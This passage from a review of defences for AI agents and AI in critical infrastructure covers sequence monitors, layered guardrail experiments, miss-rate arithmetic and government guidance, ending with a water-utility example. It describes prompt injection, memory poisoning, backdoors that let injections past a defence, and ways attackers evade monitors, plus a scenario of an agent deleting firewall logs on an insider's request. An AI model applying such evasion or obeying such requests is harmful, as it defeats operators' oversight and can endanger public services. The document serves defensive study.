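In one example, an agent checks a bank balance, lists the known payees, adds a new payee and transfers money. The third call would raise a warning because the sequence jumps ahead by two stages, and the fourth would trigger a block. But a customer's request to pay a new plumber would lead to the same four calls. The most important thing to know about ChainWatch is whether it could tell such a payment from an attack, and nobody has measured this because the system hasn't been built. Narayan and colleagues describe it as a design specification.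 They traced five published attacks through it on paper, choosing the feature values themselves, and have not estimated the probabilities in A from data.

One of the five traces also conflicts with the specification. In an attack that redirects a user's WhatsApp messages, the only rule that fires is the one for sudden jumps. Under the specification, this rule gives a warning for a person to review, but the trace shows a critical alert. If the rule works as specified, the messages might be redirected before anyone reads the warning.

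The idea is still worth testing because checks on single calls are poorly suited to catching attacks built from a sequence of individually harmless calls. Narayan and colleagues cite research in which such attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 more than 90% of the time. A test would need an adaptive attacker, since one who knew about the ten-call window could spread the attack over a longer session.

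### How much has anyone tested?

The *Agents of Chaos* review, published in November 2026, gives the broadest count of what researchers have tested. Truong-Le and colleagues screened 186 sources, kept 98, and identified 284 distinct attacks and 452 safeguards. They found 660 pairings in which a source explicitly linked a safeguard to an attack, but the sources had directly assessed the safeguard against the attack in only 278 of them.

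| Result | Pairings | Share of the 278 assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: little attack success remains | 32 | 11.5% |
| Partial: a real reduction, with important gaps | 107 | 38.5% |
| Limited: weak, indirect or easily broken protection | 139 | 50.0% |
| Not evaluated | 382 | |

Fewer than 5% of the 660 pairings therefore show strong protection. This is not the share of safeguards that work, because researchers who publish a new attack often try a few simple defences to show that it gets past them, and each of these adds a "limited" result. A single paper on poisoned document stores, for example, accounts for two such failures in the review. A strong result also holds only under the conditions of its own test, which may not have included an adaptive attacker.

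The ratings also depend on judgement. Two people coded the sources independently, then resolved their differences. Initially, one listed 412 safeguards and the other 218, with 172 in common. They agreed on what 41% of the shared safeguards protect. The paper reports no agreement rate for the strong, partial and limited ratings, so the exact split is less reliable than the finding that most pairings had no test.

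Safeguards for cleaning up after an attack are particularly scarce. Of the 452 safeguards, more than half are meant to prevent attacks and about a third to detect them, while 14 repair a compromised system and two support recovery after an incident. This gap is serious for poisoned memory and backdoors, which can remain after the operator has dealt with the original attack.

No benchmark in these reviews tests a sequence that runs from poisoned training data through runtime disruption to agent misuse. Baek and colleagues list 11 security benchmarks for agents, and runtime disruption isn't the main focus of any of them. Agent Security Bench comes closest in the variety of attacks it covers, with prompt injection, memory poisoning, backdoors and mixed attacks. AgentLAB includes a two-step sequence, in which the attacker plants a false memory and exploits it in a later task, but both steps take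 place in the agent. Narayan and colleagues say that no existing benchmark provides the labelled sequences of tool calls needed to test ChainWatch. Baek's team excluded studies of ordinary data poisoning unless they involved agents, so a suitable benchmark could exist outside their selection.

Testing each layer separately can miss failures that depend on a sequence of attacks. The Tencent framework by Yang, Zheng and colleagues checks infrastructure for known software flaws, audits the code of tools, tests agents in simulated conversations, and tries large sets of jailbreaks on models. Using different methods is sensible, because one that finds an unprotected server can't show whether a model is easy to manipulate. But a system could pass all four tests and still fail when, for example, an overloaded guardrail lets through an action caused by a backdoor. A benchmark for such sequences would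 have to measure how often the final harm occurs with and without each earlier step, and repeat the measurement with the defences switched on.

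## Do several layers of defence protect better than one?

Several layers usually protect better than one, but often by much less than you would expect from testing each layer separately. Defence in depth means using several different protections so that if one fails, the others may still stop the attack. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares it to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together can greatly reduce infections even though none is fully effective. Safety engineers also call this the Swiss cheese model, because each layer has holes, like a slice of cheese, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

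The argument for several layers is strong because no single defence stops every attack. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always fail in the same cases, they fail together 10% of the time, which is no better than using one. Real systems lie somewhere in between, but few people have measured where. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much a layer helps.

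### Multiplying miss rates

As an illustration, suppose an attack has to pass three layers that each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the attack succeeds with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, or once in 1,000 attempts. Without that assumption, the probability is

P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂),

where M₁, M₂ and M₃ are misses by the first, second and third layers. An attack that gets past the first layer may be unusually well disguised, and so harder for the others to catch. If the first miss raises the later miss rates to 80% and 50%, the attack succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4%, which is 40 times higher.

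Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem. The second layer could still miss 10% of all attacks if it missed only about 2% of the attacks the first layer caught. This resembles the single-attacker illusion, in which testers underestimate poisoning because they examine each stage of training alone. Even so, two layers that together miss 4% of attacks are better than a single layer that misses 10%.

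An attacker can also deliberately raise the miss rates of later layers. For example, the backdoor described earlier let almost every phishing injection past SecAlign. Multiplying the normal miss rates of a data filter and a SecAlign-trained model would therefore badly underestimate the risk from an attacker who had got poisoned data past the filter.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

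1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the illustration with independent layers, p is one in 1,000, so an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If p is 4%, the attacker needs only 25 attempts for roughly the same chance.

Real attempts are seldom independent, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 showed. Repeating a failed method may achieve little, but an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

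The defender can also learn from failed attacks. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding, and each failure has a 1% chance of getting the attacker permanently shut out, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 9%, however long the attacker keeps trying. Responding to blocked attacks can therefore be worth as much as adding another layer, but it works poorly against someone who can return under a new identity.

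### Common causes of failure

Layers of defence often fail together because they share something. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed guardrail framework for generative AI, lists training data, base models, policy categories and infrastructure as possible common causes of failure. Two checks built on the same model may miss the same attacks, and a backdoor in that model could affect both. If they run on the same machines, one overload can disable both, and a system that fails open will then let the action through.

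*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which discusses protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, treats common causes as a separate term. If a common cause defeats every layer with probability c, and the layers otherwise miss independently at rates q₁, q₂ and q₃, the attack succeeds with probability

c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂ × q₃.

If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and there is a 1% chance of a common failure that defeats all three, an attack succeeds about 1.1% of the time, 11 times as often as it would without the common failure. Adding a fourth layer with the same weaknesses reduces this only to 1.01%, whereas halving the chance of a common failure reduces it to 0.6%. *SAGE* points out that extra layers can't guarantee a joint miss rate below the probability of a common failure.

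It can help if the layers use different mechanisms. At the collider, one system may detect a magnet's power fault from electrical measurements before the particle beam has moved much, while others detect the beam's later movement or loss. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* warns that different mechanisms aren't necessarily independent, and that even an independent barrier can be too weak or act too late.

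Developing defences separately doesn't guarantee that they fail independently either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues later found the same pattern in programs written by 12 AI models for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent. These were ordinary programming errors, not attacks, but they are a reason to doubt that guardrails from five AI companies amount to five independent layers.

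### Experiments that compare the whole with its parts

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five checks that decide whether an agent may carry out a proposed action. Of the 1,119 actions in the test set, 560 should have been blocked. One check compared each action with 174 fixed text patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges. The pattern check alone missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges each missed 10.5% alone and 5.2% together, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

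Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem of overlapping failures; a difference in mechanism mattered more. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek and recorded which model version answered each request. The new judge's failures overlapped with the other judges' about as much as theirs did with one another.

A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud systems reduced the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals to a human as misses) but caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through. The useful measurement is the share of attacks that the existing layers let through and the new one would stop.

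The results also depended on how referrals were counted. Yang added either the rules or a fourth judge to each possible group of three judges. When referrals counted as misses, the rules caught a total of 86 actions that the groups had missed, and the fourth judge caught 22. When referrals counted as catches, the totals were 31 and 21. The first comparison is the relevant one for an operator with nobody available to review referrals.

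These results don't establish that rules and judges fail independently in general. The rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in one unfamiliar set of cases, and the rules and judges failed on the same cases much more often when tested on another team's cases. No attacker adapted to the checks, but someone who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used adaptive attackers who tried to make a chatbot answer harmful requests. The attackers succeeded on 57% of requests against six layers together, compared with 65% against the best single layer. When the layers were tested separately, 47% of requests got past every one, so the predicted success rate against all six together was 47%. Combining the layers therefore achieved less than half of the predicted improvement over the best single layer.

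The chatbot in the main experiment dates from 2023, so the comparison is more informative than the success rates. The researchers also tested four pairs of layers, and no pair did better than the stronger of its two layers alone.

The most encouraging results come from Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, who tested a guardrail system for agents on six benchmarks. The attacks included prompt injection, memory poisoning and inputs that make a model reason for too long. Local checks inspect what enters an agent and which tools it calls. Semantic checks compare messages with each agent's assigned role, and fixed rules check routes and message formats. The main results for agents using GPT-5.6 Terra were:

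| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Fixed rules only | 26.4% |
| Semantic checks only | 21.7% |
| Local checks only | 7.8% |
| Local and semantic checks | 5.1% |
| All three | 4.8% |

If the local and semantic checks had worked independently, the attack success rate with both in place would have been about 7.8% × (21.7 / 27.1) ≈ 6.2%. The measured rate was slightly lower, at 5.1%, because the two types of check stopped different attacks. Local checks cut the success rate of the slowdown attacks from 34.5% to zero, while semantic checks had no effect on them. On a benchmark of attacks that spread between agents, semantic checks halved the 24% success rate, but local checks barely changed it.

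The full system also completed enough harmless tasks to meet the researchers' standard, which they based on the unprotected agents' results. But the attacks came from benchmarks, and the test did not include an attacker who tried to defeat the combined system. The three local checks run on the same model, so they may share weaknesses that the benchmarks did not expose.

Some published figures for layered systems are calculations, not measurements. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, multiplies estimated miss rates for its layers and then adjusts the result for correlated failures. Its formula is

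P = I^(1−ρ) × W^ρ,

where I is the success rate under independence, W is the miss rate of the worst layer and ρ is the assumed degree of correlation. For three layers with 10% miss rates, the result is 0.1% if ρ is 0, 1% if ρ is 0.5 and 10% if ρ is 1. The adjustment is better than ignoring correlation, but the answer depends almost entirely on a number that somebody still has to measure.

### Paths that avoid a layer

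A layer can stop only the attacks that reach it. Suppose 5% of attacks bypass all three layers and always succeed, while the rest still succeed one time in 1,000. The overall success rate is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. Making the three layers perfect would reduce it only to 5%.

Real attacks can take routes that a layer of defence doesn't cover. The Mini Shai-Hulud worm ran code through a coding agent's settings file, so a filter on the model's input would have had nothing to inspect. Kachuee and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't monitor the internal workings of agents run by outside companies, or cover messages sent through channels it can't intercept.

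Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, states the problem as a theorem. The survey divides an agent system into seven layers: the base model, reasoning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, the software supply chain and governance. A "pure" defence bases its alerts only on information from its own layer. A "localized" attack changes information in one layer and leaves the others statistically unchanged. For a pure defence at one layer and an attack localized at another,

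P(alert | attack) = P(alert | no attack).

The proof is that the defence receives the same information with or without the attack, so it raises alerts equally often. The result is correct, but it follows directly from the two definitions and doesn't show that real defences are pure or that real attacks stay in one layer.

Many filters probably are close to pure, as Chu argues. The assumption about attacks is much harder to accept for the sequences that matter most here. A tool monitor may not detect a dormant backdoor in a model's parameters, but the backdoor becomes visible if it makes the agent send data to a stranger. Chu says the theorem doesn't cover attacks that span layers or effects an agent carries from one layer to another. The survey's three examples of attack chains all cross at least two layers.

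The survey also concludes that every layer without a defence is exploitable in the worst case. That conclusion needs a further assumption, because the theorem shows only that certain alerts won't help, not that an attack on the undefended layer would succeed. The theorem also doesn't apply to protections that work without an alert, such as a sandbox, which can limit the damage from a poisoned memory even if nothing detects the poison.

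A check on actions can therefore catch the effects of attacks that began elsewhere, but it can't replace the earlier defences. For example, if a false record in memory makes a payment look legitimate, a check that relies on the same record will approve it.

Chu's map of published research is more useful than the theorem for finding gaps. It sorts 116 papers by layer and by how long an attack takes to have its effect, which gives 28 combinations. Seven had no published defence, and three of those had documented attacks. One person did the sorting, so the exact counts are uncertain.

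### False alarms and other costs

Every check can also block legitimate work. If three checks each wrongly block 2% of legitimate actions and their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. If they always blocked the same actions, the total would be 2%. Overlap therefore reduces the total number of false alarms when checks wrongly block the same actions, but it lets more attacks through when they miss the same attacks.

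A small error rate matters more for an agent that takes many steps. If a check wrongly flags 2% of safe actions, a task of 20 safe actions has about a 67% chance of finishing without a false alarm. With three independent checks at that rate, the chance falls to about 30%.

Measured overhead varies widely. Bhowmik (2026, *The Price of Safety*) ran four memory-poisoning defences on ordinary, attack-free conversations. Together, the defences increased token use by 4.5% and caused no detectable loss of accuracy, though the test could easily have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. Two of the defences never blocked anything, and one of those could not have, because the data didn't record where messages came from.

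Accuracy also did not capture the full effect. The defence that filtered retrieved memories withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions when it ran alone, and on 8.0% when all four defences ran together. An audit of 50 memories that it withheld when running alone found a good reason to withhold only two. Most of these errors did not change the agent's answer, but they might matter more in a task where the agent needs every record.

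Layers can also interfere with each other. When Bhowmik first combined the four defences, one lost access to the memory store and failed on every question. That failure was obvious and easy to fix, but a less obvious one could have left the operator with a layer that did nothing.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's chatbot experiment showed severe interference between layers. They added a seventh layer, a guard model that classifies requests and answers, and tested the system on 100 harmless prompts. When tested separately, the layers refused 60 of the prompts between them, but the assembled system refused 83. Some layers change the instructions or the prompt the chatbot receives, so together they caused refusals that none caused separately.

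The guard model alone refused 26 of those prompts and let the main attack succeed on 3% of harmful requests. All seven layers together lowered that rate to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On these figures, most operators would be better off with the guard alone. But a second kind of attack succeeded against the guard 19% of the time, so operators still have reason to look for another layer that stops those attacks without refusing most harmless requests.

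## What design principles are proposed for AI-enabled infrastructure?

Government agencies advise the operators of power, water and transport systems to expect AI components to fail, and to design each system so that the service can continue without them. This advice is mostly voluntary. The EU has binding security rules for some of the AI used in infrastructure, but they won't apply until December 2027.

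### Why infrastructure differs from office software

Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical processes, such as pumps, railway signals and electrical substations. A failure in these systems can injure people, wreck machinery or leave a town without water, whereas a company whose office system fails may lose data or a day's work.

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) explains why ordinary security practices often don't suit industrial equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the guide with four other federal bodies. Under zero trust, a system checks every request for access instead of trusting anyone already on the network. Much of this equipment runs continuously and lasts for decades, so operators have few chances to install updates. Some older devices are so fragile that an ordinary network scan can knock them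 offline. Many also keep few logs, which makes it hard to work out afterwards what an intruder did.

Changes to this equipment are deliberately slow. CISA recommends having engineers, safety specialists, operators and maintenance staff review each change, and making a full backup immediately before and after it. That process suits a pump controller better than an AI product, whose supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year.

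Safety also depends on availability. An office security team that suspects a break-in can shut a system down while it investigates, but shutting down a waterworks could cause the harm the attacker wanted. CISA therefore calls emergency access "non-negotiable", meaning staff need a way past the normal access controls in a crisis. The accounts that provide this access are an obvious target for intruders, so the guide recommends keeping them short-lived and strictly audited.

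### Four principles for AI in operational technology

Nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) on December 3, 2025. Its four principles are:

1. Understand AI. Operators should learn how these systems fail, for instance through drift, in which a model loses accuracy as conditions move away from its training data. They should also teach staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors or their own senses.
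2. Consider whether and how to use AI in operational technology. Operators should find out whether an established technology would do the job, protect the plant's data, and ask suppliers what AI their products contain and how to turn it off.
3. Establish governance and assurance. Operators should settle who is responsible for what, test each system away from live equipment, and set thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system.
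4. Build in oversight and failsafes. Operators should list their AI components, log what goes in and out of them, and plan how to bypass or replace each one.

The firmest advice, from CISA and its partners, is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The agencies describe a plant as a series of levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Smaller predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, and language models at the business levels, possibly on data exported from the plant. If an operator keeps to this arrangement, an attacker who uses prompt injection reaches a business system first and must still get from there to the equipment.

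The agencies illustrate the second principle with a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, with the aim of cutting downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk in the example is replacing equipment too early. A model that missed a coming failure, whether through poisoning or ordinary error, could do more damage, so a real assessment should cover both mistakes.

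### Five kinds of risk from agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) sorts the risks of agents into five categories and gives an invented scenario for each. Six agencies from five countries wrote the guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on May 1. Its recommendations are arranged by stage of development rather than by risk, so the controls below are a selection.

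| Risk | Scenario | Relevant controls |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker compromises a minor tool and gains a purchasing agent's power to change contracts and approve payments | Minimum permissions, short-lived credentials, a separate identity for each agent |
| Design and configuration | A support agent keeps relying on an old permission check after an attacker compromises one of its components | A fresh check for every request, barriers between agents |
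| Behaviour | An insider asks a software-update agent to delete firewall logs as well, and it does | Adversarial testing, explicit prohibitions, human review of deletions |
| Structural | A coordination fault overloads a group of agents, and one of them then selects a malicious tool | Resource limits, a list of approved tools |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused it | Shared logs, clear responsibility for errors |

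The structural scenario comes closest to combining runtime disruption with agent misuse. The overload makes some agents produce false outputs, which other agents accept. While the system is degraded, an agent picks a tool that returns harmful instructions and compromises a second agent. But the sequence starts with a fault rather than an attack, and the agencies present it as an illustration, without evidence that it has happened. They mention data poisoning separately, as a behaviour risk.

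The overall advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to start with little autonomy and extend it gradually. An agent should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, because a hijacked agent could exempt its own actions if the decision were left to it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person join them when the stakes are high. This recommendation looks weaker than the rest because agents that run on similar models may all miss the same attack.

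### Binding law and unfinished standards

All three documents are advisory. CISA and its partners state that following theirs is voluntary and doesn't replace an operator's existing legal duties, including those under safety and cybersecurity laws.

The EU's AI Act, which is binding, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to be a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, and to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. It lists data poisoning and model poisoning among the attacks to address, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. It doesn't mention prompt injection, though the general duty to resist outside interference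 probably covers it.

Many of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU product-safety law. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

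Many infrastructure systems may fall outside these rules. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the high-risk category as narrow because a system must meet several conditions, the first being that it serves as a safety component. *Recital 55* of the Act gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. A model that warns of a dangerous loss of pressure could therefore be high-risk, while one that only helps a utility plan repairs might not be. The European Commission's published guidelines on where the boundary lies are still a draft.

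NIST is also still working on its guidance. In April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley plan to cover fail-safe operation, old equipment and graceful degradation (losing functions gradually instead of all at once), but give no date for a draft.

A second project, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, will adapt the institute's standard catalogue of security controls to AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In January, NIST promised in *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) to release the first two drafts by the end of June and the finished series in 2027. NIST last updated the project's page on October 20, and the January outline is still the newest text there.

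NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, formerly the Cyber AI Profile, is further along, and NIST is reviewing public comments on the preliminary draft. On December 9, NIST (2026) also released a draft successor to its general AI Risk Management Framework. CISA recommends the current version of that framework to infrastructure operators.

### What each shared principle interrupts

Eight design principles recur across this guidance, and each interrupts a different part of an attack. Traceable data interrupts it earliest, because an operator who knows which sensor or supplier produced each record can remove a suspect source and retrain the model.

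Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task requires. It can stop a misled agent from taking a harmful action. Designs that commit an agent to a plan before it reads outside text have a similar purpose.

Network separation blocks the route from an office computer to the equipment. CISA describes data diodes, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. An AI service on the business network can then receive pump readings, but an attacker who hijacks the service can't send commands back along the same link. The link also blocks legitimate commands, so an operator who wants AI to control equipment has to give up some of this protection. Separation can fail when staff carry files across on a memory stick or misconfigure a firewall.

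Independent physical limits can stop a bad command from causing physical damage. A relief valve, for example, opens at a set pressure regardless of what the control software does. Many plants also have a safety instrumented system, a separate controller that shuts a process down when a reading reaches a dangerous level. These controllers are programmable, and attackers have built malware for them, including Trisis. CISA therefore advises keeping them separate from the ordinary control system.

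Manual fallback addresses runtime disruption by letting people or conventional automation keep the service running if an attacker disables the AI. This depends on staff staying in practice, and CISA and its partners warn that those who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails.

Reversible actions limit how long a wrong decision does harm. A manager can cancel a draft work order but can't recall contaminated water once it has reached people's homes. Versioning and rollback apply the same idea to software by letting an operator return an agent to an earlier state.

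Monitoring gives the operator a chance to stop an attack between stages. It works only if the attacker can't alter the logs, so the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise denying agents that ability. Rehearsed recovery then removes whatever the attacker left behind. An operator that doesn't know when a model or an agent's memory was corrupted may restore a backup that is also corrupted. Keeping older backups helps, as does checking them during rehearsals.

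### A water utility's leak model and scheduling agent

Suppose a utility supplies a town from a storage tank. A leak-detection model reads a copy of the flow and pressure data and flags districts that may have a leak. A maintenance-scheduling agent reads those flags, along with equipment records and contractors' emails, and drafts work orders for repair crews. Neither can operate the pumps or valves, which conventional controllers run on a separate network.

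The table takes the layers one at a time and shows what would protect the water supply if each failed.

| Layer | Example of failure | What still protects the service |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable training data | Corrupted records teach the model to ignore leaks in one district | A fixed alarm on night-time flow, which doesn't use the model |
| The leak-detection model | The model stops answering | The same alarm and routine inspections, while the controllers keep pumping |
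| The agent's guardrail | A hostile email misleads the agent | Permissions that let the agent draft orders but not issue them |
| The agent's permissions | A configuration error lets the agent issue orders | A rule, outside the agent's control, that a planner must approve any job that shuts a main pipe |
| Human approval | The planner approves a harmful job | A call from the crew to the control room before anyone closes a valve |
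| Network separation | An intruder reaches the pump controllers | Relief valves and pressure switches that work without the network |
| Automatic control | Staff have to turn the controllers off | Stored water, and people who can run the pumps by hand |
| Manual operation | Staff can't keep up with demand | Clean backups to restore the controllers, and a plan for emergency supplies |

The fixed alarm works because people use little water at night. If a district normally draws 15 cubic metres an hour at 3 a.m., a burst pipe that loses another 10 will raise the flow to 25, and an alarm set at 20 will go off. The alarm would miss a leak of 3 cubic metres an hour, which a good model might find. When the model fails, the utility loses more water to small leaks but can still detect a serious burst.

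The model and the alarm rely on the same flow meter, so if someone tampers with it, both may miss the leak. A technician with a portable gauge can check for the leak without relying on that meter. CISA and its partners want staff to know how to use alternative measurements like this.

Stored water gives the utility time to switch to manual operation. If the tank holds V cubic metres of usable water, the town uses d an hour and the pumps supply s an hour, with d greater than s, the supply lasts

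V / (d − s) hours.

With 3,000 cubic metres in the tank, a demand of 250 an hour and no pumping, the town has 12 hours of water. That is enough if staff can reach the pumps and start them by hand in three hours, but not if the only person who knows how is two days away. An exercise can reveal this problem before an attack happens.

The utility can let the agent fail closed, because a delay in scheduling does little immediate harm. If the guardrail stops responding, the agent stops too, and the crews work from the last approved schedule. The pumps, by contrast, should keep running under conventional control when an AI component fails.

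These layers protect less well against slow harm. Suppose the agent, through an attack or an ordinary mistake, keeps postponing the inspection of an important pump. Each delay looks minor, and a planner could easily reverse it, so nothing triggers an alarm until the pump breaks. Network separation doesn't help, because repair crews carry out the agent's decisions in the plant. The utility needs a simple rule outside the agent that refers any overdue safety inspection to a person.

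### Approval fatigue, cost and missing pass marks

Human approval appears throughout the guidance, but reviewing every request can take up most of a working day. If the scheduling agent proposes 200 changes a day and the planner spends two minutes on each, the review takes six hours and 40 minutes. If one change in 10,000 is harmful, the planner will see one about every 50 days and may well approve it out of habit.

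False alarms add to staff workload. If the leak model checks 300 districts every night and wrongly flags 1% of them, it produces about 42 false alarms a fortnight. If there is only one real leak in that time, staff will soon learn to expect a false alarm. CISA and its partners warn that such errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sensibly propose classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and applying safeguards to match. If only ten of the 200 daily changes could interrupt the supply or would be hard to undo, the planner can review those in 20 minutes. An attacker would then try to make a harmful change look routine, so the planner should also check a random sample of the other 190. The agencies give no evidence on how many requests a person can review carefully, so an operator would have to find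 out by adding unannounced test cases to the queue.

Small operators may struggle to pay for these protections. CISA acknowledges that tools to inventory all of a plant's equipment might be too expensive, and suggests concentrating on the largest or most important parts of the network. A small utility also has little power to make a large supplier disclose how its AI works. Several companies that sell security products, including Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, contributed to the 2025 guidance, which is a reason to check whether a cheaper measure would be enough.

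Some of the best measures cost very little. A utility doesn't need new equipment to deny an agent control of the pumps or to turn down an AI product it doesn't need. Manual fallback costs more because it takes trained staff, and so does securing old controllers when the only way to do it is to replace them. Without outside money, a small operator's most realistic option is often to keep AI away from anything the service depends on.

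Another objection is that so many restrictions give up the benefits of automation, especially speed. The official documents don't fully agree on this point. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would confine agents to low-risk tasks and put resilience ahead of efficiency. Sheh and Stanley include agents that respond to cyberattacks autonomously, with tested guardrails, among the systems that critical infrastructure may use. An agent that waits for approval may respond too late to a fast attack, but an attacker who hijacks an agent that can disconnect equipment can use it to cause disruption.

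Operators can keep many of the benefits of AI without giving it control. A leak model saves water by showing people where to dig, and the generator company's targets depend on better predictions, which maintenance staff can act on. Where speed matters, an operator can approve a few reversible actions in advance. An agent could reasonably be allowed to disconnect an office laptop, since at worst this interrupts one employee's work, but a human should decide whether to disconnect a pump controller unless the plant can run safely without it.

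The guidance also sets few measurable thresholds. In the generator example, the safety and security requirements contain just one number, an 80% limit on network bandwidth use. False alarms should be "rare", but the agencies don't say how rare. An operator could follow every recommendation and still not know whether its agent was secure enough to deploy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that gaps in current testing methods make reliable validation of agents' security "nearly impossible".

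A single national pass mark could mislead, because the same attack success rate is far more dangerous for an agent that controls pumps than for one that drafts work orders. The measurable steps that Sheh and Stanley promise may eventually help, but operators can already set their own limits for the parts of the system they know how to test. The water utility could require a yearly exercise in which staff switch off both AI systems, run the pumps by hand and restore a clean backup within the 12 hours that its tank allows.
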